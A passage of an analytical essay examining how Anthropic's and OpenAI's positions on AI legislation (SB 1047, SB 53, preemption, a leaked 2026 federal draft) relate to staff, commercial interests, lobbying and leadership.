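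Anthropic proposed to rely on deterrence instead. Developers would have to publish a safety protocol but could decide what went into it. The state could act against a company that didn't publish a protocol, didn't follow it, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe happened, the quality of the protocol would be a factor in judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A company with a poor protocol might share liability for an attack that someone else carried out with its model. Anthropic accepted that courts shouldn't blame a laptop maker when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, but argued that developers can train an AI system to refuse.

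So the company wanted fewer rules in advance and was willing to accept more liability afterwards. One weakness of this approach is that the threat of a lawsuit deters the worst disasters least, because a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth.

The letter also contained many smaller requests. Anthropic wanted to remove identity checks on large cloud customers and a rule on uniform pricing. It wanted whistleblower protections to cover only employees who reported false statements or a failure to follow the protocol. It asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident, because a short deadline would distract the people handling the incident. It promised its support only if legislators made all the changes.

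Legislators made about half of the changes Anthropic had requested to SB 1047. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom on August 21, the same day OpenAI wrote to oppose the bill (Anthropic (2024)). The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and left the state with much less power to act before any harm. But a different state agency could now set binding requirements for auditors, and the attorney general could still ask a court for orders before anything went wrong. The bill also kept the 72-hour deadline, the cloud checks and the broad whistleblower protections.

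Amodei concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but said the company was not certain. He set out the arguments for and against the bill without asking Newsom to sign it. Anthropic had gone from opposition to lukewarm support in 29 days, and the obvious reason is that the bill had changed.

Dempsey's signature on the first letter may be weak evidence of who decided the position. In a December 2026 post, Amodei recalled spending many hours a day on SB 1047 for several weeks. He said he had drafted alternative versions of the bill himself and written most of the letter to the legislature, according to the translation in the Chinese news report *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (凤凰网, 2026). He also phoned Newsom and tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition, an effort he thought had nearly worked.

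Amodei was defending Anthropic's record when he wrote this, so he had a reason to emphasize his own effort. But he signed the August letter, which repeats much of the July argument, and his account is easy to believe. If it is right, a different head of state policy would probably have sent Wicks much the same letter. Amodei also mentioned reading thoughtful skeptics such as Dean Ball, whom OpenAI hired two years later, so a company can evidently take in arguments from people it doesn't employ.

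### The moratorium and SB 53

The next test was the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Amodei opposed in the New York Times on June 5, 2025. *In 10 years, all bets are off* reports that he predicted AI could fundamentally change the world within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". He wanted Congress to write transparency rules for AI companies instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*.

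Several former Biden officials had joined Anthropic by then and could have influenced this decision. But Amodei had already given the main reason for it in August 2024, when he told Newsom that although the federal government might in theory be the best regulator of catastrophic risks, Congress probably wouldn't act in time. Anyone who believed that would object to a law that barred states from acting for a decade.

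After vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked academics and other experts for recommendations. Anthropic welcomed their draft report, noting that it already did many of the things they suggested. State Senator Scott Wiener then shaped SB 53 around the experts' findings. Amodei says that Anthropic also wrote an earlier, stronger draft of the bill, which became one of its inputs, and that Wiener had to compromise so that at least one other large AI company would support the bill or stay neutral.

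Press reports from the time broadly support the claim about compromise. KQED reported that Wiener had narrowed the bill the week before Anthropic endorsed it, and linked to a Politico article that said the changes appeared to reflect input from OpenAI and others. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening of the bill to tech industry lobbying.

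Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8, four days before the legislature's deadline, and was the first large AI company to do so. It said it still preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It also criticized the "prescriptive technical mandates" in the previous year's bill, SB 1047. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic had "mixed feelings" about that bill because precise tests would soon go out of date.

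### Did the bill move, or did the company?

| What Anthropic asked for in July 2024 | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Developers publish a safety protocol and choose its contents | The same, for large developers |
| Penalties for breaking or misdescribing the protocol | The same, up to $1 million per violation |
| No state agency that sets safety standards | The same |
| No identity checks on cloud customers, no pricing rule | The same |
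| 15 days to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| Whistleblower protections limited to false statements and broken protocols | Also protects reports of serious danger to the public from catastrophic risk |
| The state can act before harm if a catastrophe is imminent | No such power |
| A poor protocol counts against the developer after a catastrophe | No such rule |

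The legislation changed more than Anthropic's position did. SB 53 gave Anthropic nearly everything it had asked for in the first five rows of the table, and in the last two it was more lenient on developers than Anthropic's own proposal. In his August letter, Amodei had warned that transparency alone would let companies publish weak plans and face only public disapproval. He called stronger incentives "essential", but a year later Anthropic endorsed a bill with mild fines and no new liability.

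Anthropic gave some ground on whistleblower protections. In 2024 it worried that broad protections would encourage spurious complaints and leaks of trade secrets, but in 2025 it praised protections that were broader than it had wanted. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who could use them, so Anthropic's position changed less than it appears.

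The close match may not be the result of Anthropic's lobbying. Newsom had already vetoed the stricter approach, and Wiener needed a bill Newsom would sign. Anthropic also modeled its requests on what several labs were already doing voluntarily, so any law that required those practices would have looked a lot like the July letter.

Anthropic's position on future rules changed more. In July 2024 it wanted California to be able to raise the law's computing threshold so that fewer models would be covered over time. When it endorsed SB 53, it was concerned that the threshold might miss some powerful models. It had previously opposed having an agency set standards, but now wanted regulators to be able to update the rules. It also asked for developers to disclose more about their tests.

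Before Anthropic hired Elizabeth Kelly, who had run the AI Safety Institute, the company had already said which way it expected to go. Amodei had told Newsom that prescriptive rules could start to make sense in as little as two or three years, once the industry had better-established practices. Kelly might well favor more detailed disclosure of tests, and she may have helped work out the specifics.

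### Who ran state policy?

| Date | Anthropic's position | Who led the relevant work | Officials hired in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 23, 2024 | Would support SB 1047 if amended | Hank Dempsey, state policy | Not yet hired |
| August 21, 2024 | Benefits of SB 1047 "likely outweigh" its costs | Amodei signed the letter | Not yet hired |
| June 5, 2025 | Opposed the moratorium | Amodei wrote the essay | Kelly and Tarun Chhabra on staff, Ben Buchanan advising |
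| September 8, 2025 | Endorsed SB 53 | Head of state policy unclear | As in June |
| April 2026 | Opposed a liability shield in Illinois | Cesar Fernandez, state policy | No public role |
| October 2026 | Circulated a draft federal bill | Anthony Cimino, federal affairs | No public role |

The former federal officials can't have shaped the 2024 letters. They could have joined the discussions about SB 53, but they don't appear in public accounts of the endorsement, and Chhabra and Buchanan's expertise was in national security. Anthropic probably didn't need their advice to endorse a bill that met most of its requests from the year before.

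Fernandez is more likely to have changed the company's position, because Anthropic began supporting much stricter state rules while he was in charge. In 2024, Anthropic had been uneasy about one mandatory audit a year. In July 2026, Fernandez told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting were "no longer sufficient safety measures for the most powerful AI systems". By September, Anthropic was supporting a Massachusetts proposal that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, while other big technology companies opposed it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI asked Massachusetts for something closer to the Illinois law.

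But the whole company was moving in this direction. In June 2026 it had published its Advanced AI Framework, which called for independent testing and government power to block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". The framework would cover models trained with a tenth of SB 53's threshold for computing power, if their developers were large enough, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Amodei made the same case in an essay. Fernandez was applying this national policy to state bills. The policy came about two years after Amodei had said that stricter rules might make sense in two or three years.

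Anthropic also kept its 2024 position on liability after Fernandez replaced Dempsey. Dempsey's letter had treated liability as the main reason for companies to be careful. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI backed the liability shield in Illinois, Fernandez called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". A new head of state policy could have dropped the point to please the rest of the industry.

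Anthropic was more flexible about details. It supported New York's RAISE Act even though the act has a 72-hour reporting deadline, which Anthropic had called counterproductive in 2024. Presumably the deadline had never mattered enough to determine whether the company supported a bill.

### The October 2026 draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. A company spokesperson said the draft turned the June framework's proposals into a bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

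Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and regularly examine the labs and their models. The labs could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent danger would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

The department could then ask a federal court to block the model, but it would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that no other agency or official could suspend a model.

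The draft would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier models, but leave laws on child safety and civil rights alone. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the laws it would override include SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law requiring yearly audits. Anthropic had supported all three.

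Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July that would also override these state laws. The FRONTIER Act sets standards for evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the court would have to consider how an order might harm the developer and its users, but not how the lack of one might harm the public. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it would probably make dangerous models harder to block than they are now.

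Hashim liked some of it, including better provisions on company security, on models that escape control and on AI systems that automate AI research. But the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counted as a safe model. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, where the company asked for regulators who could update the rules as the technology changed.

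Cimino, the head of federal affairs, replied publicly within days, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft was a discussion text and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Its thresholds came from California law, and he agreed that it was probably time to revisit them. He thought courts should have to apply a meaningful standard before halting a model, but not one so high that the government could never use the power.

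Cimino said that any override of state laws should be narrow, "even scalpel-like". He admitted that the draft's wording was "not precise enough" and promised to clarify that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down its models. That would allow a shutdown rule like the one in SB 1047.

Cimino had compared the court process to emergency orders on workplace safety. Mowshowitz was not persuaded, because a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He thought the government should be able to take a model down and argue about it afterwards, and he suspected Anthropic of putting its business interests first.

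Amodei later defended the role of courts, arguing that agencies with unlimited power over releases may never develop a rigorous process and can end up approving too much, while agencies that must justify their decisions to a court tend to be more careful. This is a reasonable argument for some kind of review, but it doesn't explain why the draft told courts to give no deference to either the department or the evaluators, since that would make things difficult for even a very careful agency.

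### Was this a new position on preemption?

Anthropic had long preferred a federal standard. Amodei told Newsom so in 2024, and the company repeated it when it endorsed SB 53. In June 2026 it asked Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law, the Miami Herald reported. Quartz (2026) described this as a law at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own proposal. The company had opposed the moratorium because it offered no federal rules in exchange. The October draft offered some, so in that respect it fits Anthropic's earlier position.

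Cimino went a little further, saying that since 2024 Anthropic had wanted Congress to override state AI safety laws only in return for a "very strong federal standard". The two SB 1047 letters contain nothing about overriding state law. It was also doubtful that the draft met the company's own test, because its power to block models was narrower than the one in the June framework, and it would have replaced an Illinois law that Amodei considered the strongest in the country.

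One of the most criticized provisions was not new either. Fernandez had told WIRED in July that only the federal government should be able to block a model, though he called it an evolving conversation. Anthropic's models had gone offline in June after a government order, which could explain why it wanted a court involved. Fernandez also said federal policy wasn't his job, so he and the federal team apparently shared this view because it was the company's.

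The larger change came in December, when Amodei wrote that federal rules should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. Under that approach, companies could still face a patchwork of stricter state laws, which Anthropic had said it wanted to avoid when it endorsed SB 53. Amodei was answering critics of the draft, and Anthropic had made no obvious change to its policy team in the seven weeks since the leak.

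Staff may have had more influence on the October text. Amodei said that he had told his team to turn the framework into legislative language but had never read the draft, and that its preemption clause was too broad. In 2024, he had spent weeks working through SB 1047. The lobbyists Rogan Kersh studied did much as they liked when their employers weren't watching, and something similar may have happened here: the staff followed Amodei's general policy but settled an important detail themselves. The broad clause would have been hard to predict from their backgrounds. Cuéllar, who by then led government relations, had co-led the study behind SB 53, one of the laws the draft would have overridden.

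## How far do commercial interests explain the positions?

Commercial interests might explain the broad preemption clause in Anthropic's draft bill better than the drafters' backgrounds do, since following one national set of rules costs a company less than following fifty state ones. If any lab with Anthropic's business would have wanted the same clause, the drafters' backgrounds explain little about why it is there.

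Commercial interest can explain almost any position after the fact. We can say that a lab opposes a safety bill to avoid costs, or that it supports the bill to improve its reputation or make trouble for its rivals. To test the idea, we have to predict what a company will ask for from its products, costs and customers, and count the prediction as wrong if the company asks for the opposite. We can't excuse a wrong prediction by saying the company wanted a better reputation, because that could excuse any wrong prediction.

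### What each company stood to gain

The table describes five companies roughly as they were in early 2025.

| | Main revenue | Chips and data centers | Model weights | Published safety procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Subscriptions and paid access to its models | Rents most of its computing | Closed | Since 2023 |
| Anthropic | Paid access to its models, mostly by businesses | Rents from Amazon and Google, which are also investors | Closed | Since 2023 |
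| Google | Advertising, with a growing cloud business | Designs its own chips and rents computing to others | Mostly closed | Since 2024 |
| Meta | Advertising | Buys chips for its own data centers | Open | Since 2025 |
| Nvidia | Chips for data centers | Sells to the labs and their suppliers | A minor product | Not a frontier lab |

Strict bills such as SB 1047 would have cost every developer money. Meta had the most to lose because it could not recall a model once people had downloaded it. A disclosure law like SB 53 would have cost a lab with published safety procedures very little, so we would expect such a lab to be nearly indifferent on commercial grounds.

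If commercial interests alone determined the positions, all four developers would have welcomed a moratorium on state laws, because having no rules is cheaper than having one set. They would also have wanted the government to treat training on copyrighted work as fair use. That includes Anthropic, which authors and music publishers were already suing.

Restricting chip exports to China reduces Nvidia's sales but benefits the labs, because their Chinese rivals get less computing power and more chips are left for American buyers. The extra supply could now be worth a lot to Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, so a 1% fall in prices would save it about $8 billion if none of the contracts had fixed prices. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* lists a commitment of more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud service and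 reported payments to xAI of $1.25 billion a month. But Amodei was already asking for tight controls in January 2025, when Anthropic was far smaller.

The Diffusion Rule also limited what American companies could build and sell in friendly countries. Google and Nvidia wanted to do business there, and OpenAI and Anthropic rented computing power from companies that did, so all four had a commercial reason to want a looser rule.

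The next table compares these predictions with what the companies did in 2024 and 2025.

| | Oppose SB 1047 | Support a moratorium or similar preemption | Chips for China | Loosen the Diffusion Rule | Protect fair use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | As predicted | As predicted | Partly (controls "could" expand) | As predicted | As predicted |
| Google | As predicted | As predicted | No specific request | As predicted | As predicted |
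| Meta | As predicted | As predicted | Not known | Not known | As predicted |
| Anthropic | Opposite, after amendments | Opposite | As predicted (tighter) | Opposite | Partly (through a coalition) |
| Nvidia | No clear interest | No clear interest | As predicted (looser) | As predicted | No clear interest |

Fourteen of the predictions are correct, two are partly correct and three are wrong. This score overstates how well commercial interests explain the positions, because anyone making the predictions today already knows the answers.

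All three misses are Anthropic's, and its business is a lot like OpenAI's. Both sell access to closed models, rent their computing and had safety procedures before any state required them. By September 2026 both were worth close to $1 trillion, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). OpenAI has far more consumers, so it has more to fear from state laws on matters such as children's use of chatbots. But its formal preemption request in March 2025 covered only the security of frontier models, an area where state bills treated the two labs alike.

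Anthropic's defense of the Diffusion Rule is also odd because it asked the government to tighten the rule, while Google, one of its main backers, complained about the rule and wanted it loosened. According to The State of AI, Google supplies Anthropic with computing and reportedly owns about 14% of it.

OpenAI's lobbying against SB 53 is a smaller puzzle. The law mostly required things OpenAI was already doing. The company may have worried less about California's bill than about 49 other states writing their own, which would be a less direct commercial reason.

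### Was Anthropic trying to burden its rivals?

David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is a commercial theory that could correctly predict some of the Anthropic positions counted as misses. Sacks made the charge in October 2025 in response to an essay in which Jack Clark described being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) quotes Sacks blaming Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

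A large company might willingly bear the cost of a safety law because the law would burden smaller rivals more. Suppose compliance costs every company $5 million a year. Anthropic's sales were running at $7 billion a year that October, so it would spend about 0.07% of its revenue on compliance, while a startup with revenue of $50 million would spend 10%.

This works only if the law applies to the startup. But the heavier duties in SB 53 and New York's final law start at $500 million in yearly revenue, about a fourteenth of Anthropic's, and most startups don't train models large enough for the lighter duties to apply.

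Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported the exemption for smaller companies and had proposed an early version of it. He added that it would make no sense for Anthropic to damage startups, because tens of thousands of them worked with the company and they were among its most important customers. This second argument is good for startups that build products on Anthropic's models, but not for those that train competing ones. Anthropic's support for the exemption is stronger evidence that it did not intend to harm startups, because the exemption protects both groups.

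A better version of the charge is that Anthropic wants to burden other large labs. James Lewis, a former diplomat, told the New York Post that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors" (Earle 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). A lab with established safety procedures might gain from a law that required less careful rivals to create their own.

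But OpenAI and Google had such procedures too, and would have gained as well. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI fought SB 53 and that Anthropic was the only major lab to back it. If capture was a good strategy, it is strange that only one large lab tried it.

Anthropic also repeatedly asked for rules that would cost little to comply with. In 2024 it wanted developers to write their own safety protocols, and its October 2026 draft bill would have let evaluators certify themselves. These requests are consistent with wanting light regulation for itself, but they would do little to burden anyone else.

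Sacks soon attributed a different motive to Anthropic. According to 404 Media, he wrote that the real issue was the company's plan to "backdoor Woke AI" and other rules through Democratic states. This political motive doesn't fit easily with the first one, because a company pursuing a political cause might accept losses that a company trying to corner a market would not. The investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", but his firm had invested in the company.

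Stricter rules could still help Anthropic in one legitimate way. If it spends heavily on testing and its rivals don't, a law requiring everyone to test would remove its disadvantage at little extra cost. Mowshowitz interprets its stock market filing to mean that Anthropic would slow its development only if the whole industry did the same. A company in that position has a commercial reason to want binding rules, but only because its leaders had already chosen to spend more on safety than the market required.

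### What Anthropic's positions have cost

A company that keeps a position after it becomes expensive probably has some reason besides profit. Anthropic's decision to stop serving Chinese-owned companies is a fairly clear example. If it lost between $200 million and $500 million in revenue, that was about 3 to 7% of its annualized revenue at the time. But keeping its models from Chinese rivals could also protect its lead, so the decision may still have been partly commercial.

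The harm to its business from supporting state laws is harder to measure. That support annoyed the White House, which buys AI, regulates exports and can hinder the company in other ways. The analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that anyone betting on these companies should have expected government intervention. A lab interested only in profit would probably have avoided a public fight with the administration over SB 53, a law that changed little about its own work.

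Anthropic's largest known political setback came from its dispute with the Pentagon, which was about military uses of its models, not AI regulation. The dispute led the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and it led President Trump to say in February 2026 that he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products.

In August, a California federal judge ruled that the label was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government during contract negotiations, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. A divided appeals court in Washington upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic told investors that the dispute could seriously harm its reputation however the case ends, and that customers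 might delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

Anthropic's losses from the Pentagon dispute were not a cost of supporting SB 53, because the company could have accepted or refused the Pentagon's terms whatever position it took on state bills. The dispute does make it more believable that the company's leaders will sometimes give up money for a principle, but the direct loss was modest. The $200 million defense agreement covered two years, while Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone at $16.8 billion. The designation threatened a much larger loss, but that loss is evidence of conviction only to the extent that the company foresaw it.

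### Lobbying

Both labs have sharply increased their federal lobbying, though the older technology companies still spend more. The figures for the first half of 2026 come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which draws on the Financial Times.

| | Federal lobbying, January to June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About $6.5 million | Little change from recent years |
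| Microsoft | About $5 million | Little change from recent years |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | Nearly tripled |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | Nearly doubled |

*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, more than any other large technology company. According to the Revolving Door Project, Anthropic paid outside lobbying firms $1.54 million in the first half of the year, and OpenAI paid them $660,000. Companies normally include these fees in their own lobbying totals, so adding the fees to those totals would probably count them twice.

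Two published counts of AI companies' lobbying spending evidently use different methods. According to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, up 23% from the second, which implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic reported $3.17 million of that, which would leave about $2.9 million for Nvidia. But *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) found that Anthropic outspent Nvidia in the second quarter, when Anthropic spent only about $2 million.

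Federal totals also exclude lobbying in the states, where much of the fight has taken place. OpenAI reported spending over $300,000 on lobbying in California for the 2025–2026 legislative session and nearly $140,000 in New York in 2025, according to Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026).

These are small sums for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter to $16.8 billion, so its second-quarter revenue must have been about $11.6 billion. Its federal lobbying in the second quarter came to about 17 cents for every $1,000 of revenue. A company can spend that little on lobbying without carefully working out whether it will pay off.

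### Leading the Future and its rivals

The election money is much larger. Leading the Future, a super PAC, planned to spend $125 million in 2026 to elect supporters of lighter AI regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave the group $50 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025, and the group said they would give another $25 million in 2026.

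*Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told OpenAI's staff in June that he felt terrible about the distraction and had no plans to give more. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had said that no outside political group spoke for it. In July, a group of unhappy employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance.

People disagree about how far the first $25 million represents OpenAI's interests. Brockman called it a personal donation, and OpenAI said it neither directed Leading the Future nor knew about its operations. The Revolving Door Project thinks this is hard to reconcile with a Wall Street Journal report that Lehane took part in early conversations about the group. Both could be true, since someone can help plan a group without running it later. Brockman also has a large financial stake in OpenAI, so even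 a personal donation could serve the company's interests.

Anthropic gave Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports AI safeguards, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) described the first gift as money to back candidates. In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) said the group could use both donations only for public education and policy work, not to influence elections. This restriction matters less than it seems, because the group can use the donations for education and spend more of its other money on campaigns.

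Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, when Anthropic had given only its first $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Even with its second gift, Anthropic supplied at most about 40% of the total.

Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favors AI regulation (Baeza Garcia, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, 2026). InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Amodei and five employees gave more than $2.2 million to the Public First super PAC. In April, Anthropic registered a separate committee, AnthroPAC, which collects voluntary contributions from its employees and was expected to support candidates of both parties (Whale Alert, *Anthropic Registers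 AnthroPAC With FEC Amid Pentagon Dispute*, 2026).

The two sides' biggest clash was over the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act. The Leading the Future and Public First networks spent $50.7 million in primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose him, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept. Bores lost by just over 4,000 votes. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. That suggests the donors cared more about which Democrats and Republicans reached Congress than about which party won.

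The published figures are incomplete. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules.

### What the money can and can't tell us

Heavy spending on a subject is good evidence that the spender considers it important. The Brockmans' $25 million was about 11 times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic's $40 million was about 11 times its own lobbying spending.

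Political giving is poor evidence of motive. The Campaign Legal Center treats more than $180 million in political gifts from OpenAI, Anthropic and four technology leaders as one industry buying the policies it wants, although the total includes money for both sides of the debate over regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation, which overlooks Anthropic's $40 million. Anthropic gave that money in support of required testing, fines and a government power to block dangerous models, all of which would apply to Anthropic itself. It was also supporting tighter chip controls, which suit its business well. The size of the gift doesn't show which of these aims mattered more to the company.

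### A range of positions

Commercial interests seem to determine a company's position when they are large and don't conflict. Nvidia was unlikely to campaign against selling its own chips, and Meta was unlikely to ask for limits on open models while it was giving them away. All the labs wanted power for data centers and more government customers. Anthropic also followed its interests in such cases. When the government took Anthropic's best models off the market in June 2026, the company agreed to new security commitments within weeks.

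Commercial interests constrained the labs' positions less on the state bills. When SB 53 passed, its maximum fine was about one seven-thousandth of Anthropic's annualized revenue. Supporting or opposing the bill made almost no direct difference to a large lab's profits. Preemption mattered more, but a company could reasonably expect to make money under either a federal standard or a few similar state laws, and OpenAI eventually pursued both.

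Large stakes don't always decide the matter either, as the Pentagon dispute showed. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic's leaders are unusually free to turn down profitable work. Anthropic explained in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must legally balance its stockholders' financial interests against the long-term benefit of humanity, and that a company its founders own will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. The legal duty can't be the whole reason, because OpenAI's business has also been a public benefit corporation since October 2025. The founders' control may matter more, since outside investors can't easily replace the company's leaders.

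Commercial interests therefore explain most of what the companies' positions have in common, but little of the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. Either lab could have taken the other's side on SB 53 at little financial cost, so we can't tell from their finances whether policy staff or chief executives made the choice.

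## How far do the companies' leaders explain the positions?

OpenAI and Anthropic have similar businesses and have hired many officials from the same administration, but their chief executives are very different. Dario Amodei was a senior researcher at OpenAI until 2020, when he left to found Anthropic with several colleagues. His views and those of Sam Altman, who still runs OpenAI, might explain why the companies disagree. But a chief executive speaks for the company, so his public statements will usually match its positions regardless of who decided them.

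### The crisis of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of the company's employees threatened to leave, and within five days OpenAI had agreed to take him back. Gordon (2023) reported that the new board would include the former Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers and Bret Taylor, who had helped run the software company Salesforce. Three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman left the board, including Helen Toner, an expert on AI policy.

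Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 along with three new directors. Mowshowitz thought Altman looked "firmly back in control", though the new directors had no known strong ties to him and might not side with him in another crisis.

The crisis also brought Altman closer to the people who had helped him. He later credited Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, and the investor Ron Conway with saving OpenAI (Rogelberg, 2025, *Sam Altman says Airbnb’s CEO and a ‘legendary’ VC saved OpenAI*). Chris Lehane, who had run policy at Airbnb, was also advising Altman. Lapowsky describes the episode as a turning point in OpenAI's leadership, strategy and structure. About four months later, OpenAI sent the Commerce Department comments that no longer mentioned licenses, and by late April Lehane was an OpenAI vice president.

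The crisis could have caused both changes. Altman came out of it with more power and fewer critics above him, so he could hire an aggressive political operative and drop a proposal he no longer liked. Lehane's arrival and the new policy would then have coincided even if Lehane had no influence on the policy. But the crisis may also have led Altman to hire Lehane, who then talked him out of licensing. Lehane was advising Altman for the whole period, so the dates fit both accounts.

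The crisis may not have changed OpenAI's policy much. The company had already lobbied for lighter European rules in 2022, and Google came to ask for much the same things as OpenAI without a similar crisis. The board's public complaint was about Altman's candor, not regulation. Altman doesn't seem to have publicly disowned his licensing proposal until April 2025, 17 months after his return. The crisis better explains why nobody at OpenAI was in a position to stop him from disowning it.

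### Altman's retreat from licensing

On April 11, 2025, Chris Anderson, the head of TED, asked Altman on stage whether he still believed in the safety agency he had proposed to the Senate in 2023. "I have learned more about how the government works," Altman replied, according to the transcript in The Singju Post, and he no longer thought it was "quite the right policy proposal". He still wanted outsiders to test very advanced models, perhaps under a framework that the companies wrote themselves.

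Four weeks later Altman was back in the Senate. Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) records Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, asking how harmful it would be to create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He explained that American companies needed computing power, algorithms and data, and that foreign rivals would win if rules kept them from building good products. He didn't discuss whether a government could approve models without doing that damage.

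Brian Schatz, a Democrat, then said he didn't think anyone on his side was proposing European-style approval, and asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no, and that "some policy is good", but that he had become "more afraid that it could go too far" as he learned more about how the world works. He compared AI to air travel, where passengers trust that a plane is safe without testing it. The comparison was odd, because a government has to certify an airliner before it carries passengers. In 2023 OpenAI had used air travel as an example of an industry that needs licenses.

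A new government is the obvious explanation for this change. Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was mainly representing his business and fitting in with the mood. The TED interview is some evidence against that, because Anderson was worried about AI and had praised Altman as an eloquent advocate of safety, so standing by the proposal would have been the easy answer. Altman dropped it anyway, though in milder words than he used with Cruz. He may really have changed his mind and then adjusted his tone to the audience.

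Altman also went further than the other three witnesses at the hearing. Senator Maria Cantwell asked all four whether the country needed its standards agency, NIST, to set AI standards. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the heads of the chip designer AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." All four faced the same committee under the same administration, so politics alone doesn't explain the difference. The difference was small, however, since Altman later said he would be fine with the government adopting standards that the industry had worked out.

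His statements have since become more favorable to government testing.

| Date | Audience | Government approval of models | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Senate | Licenses for the most powerful models | By companies and outsiders, with published results |
| April 2025 | TED | Not "quite the right policy proposal" | By outsiders, perhaps under the companies' own framework |
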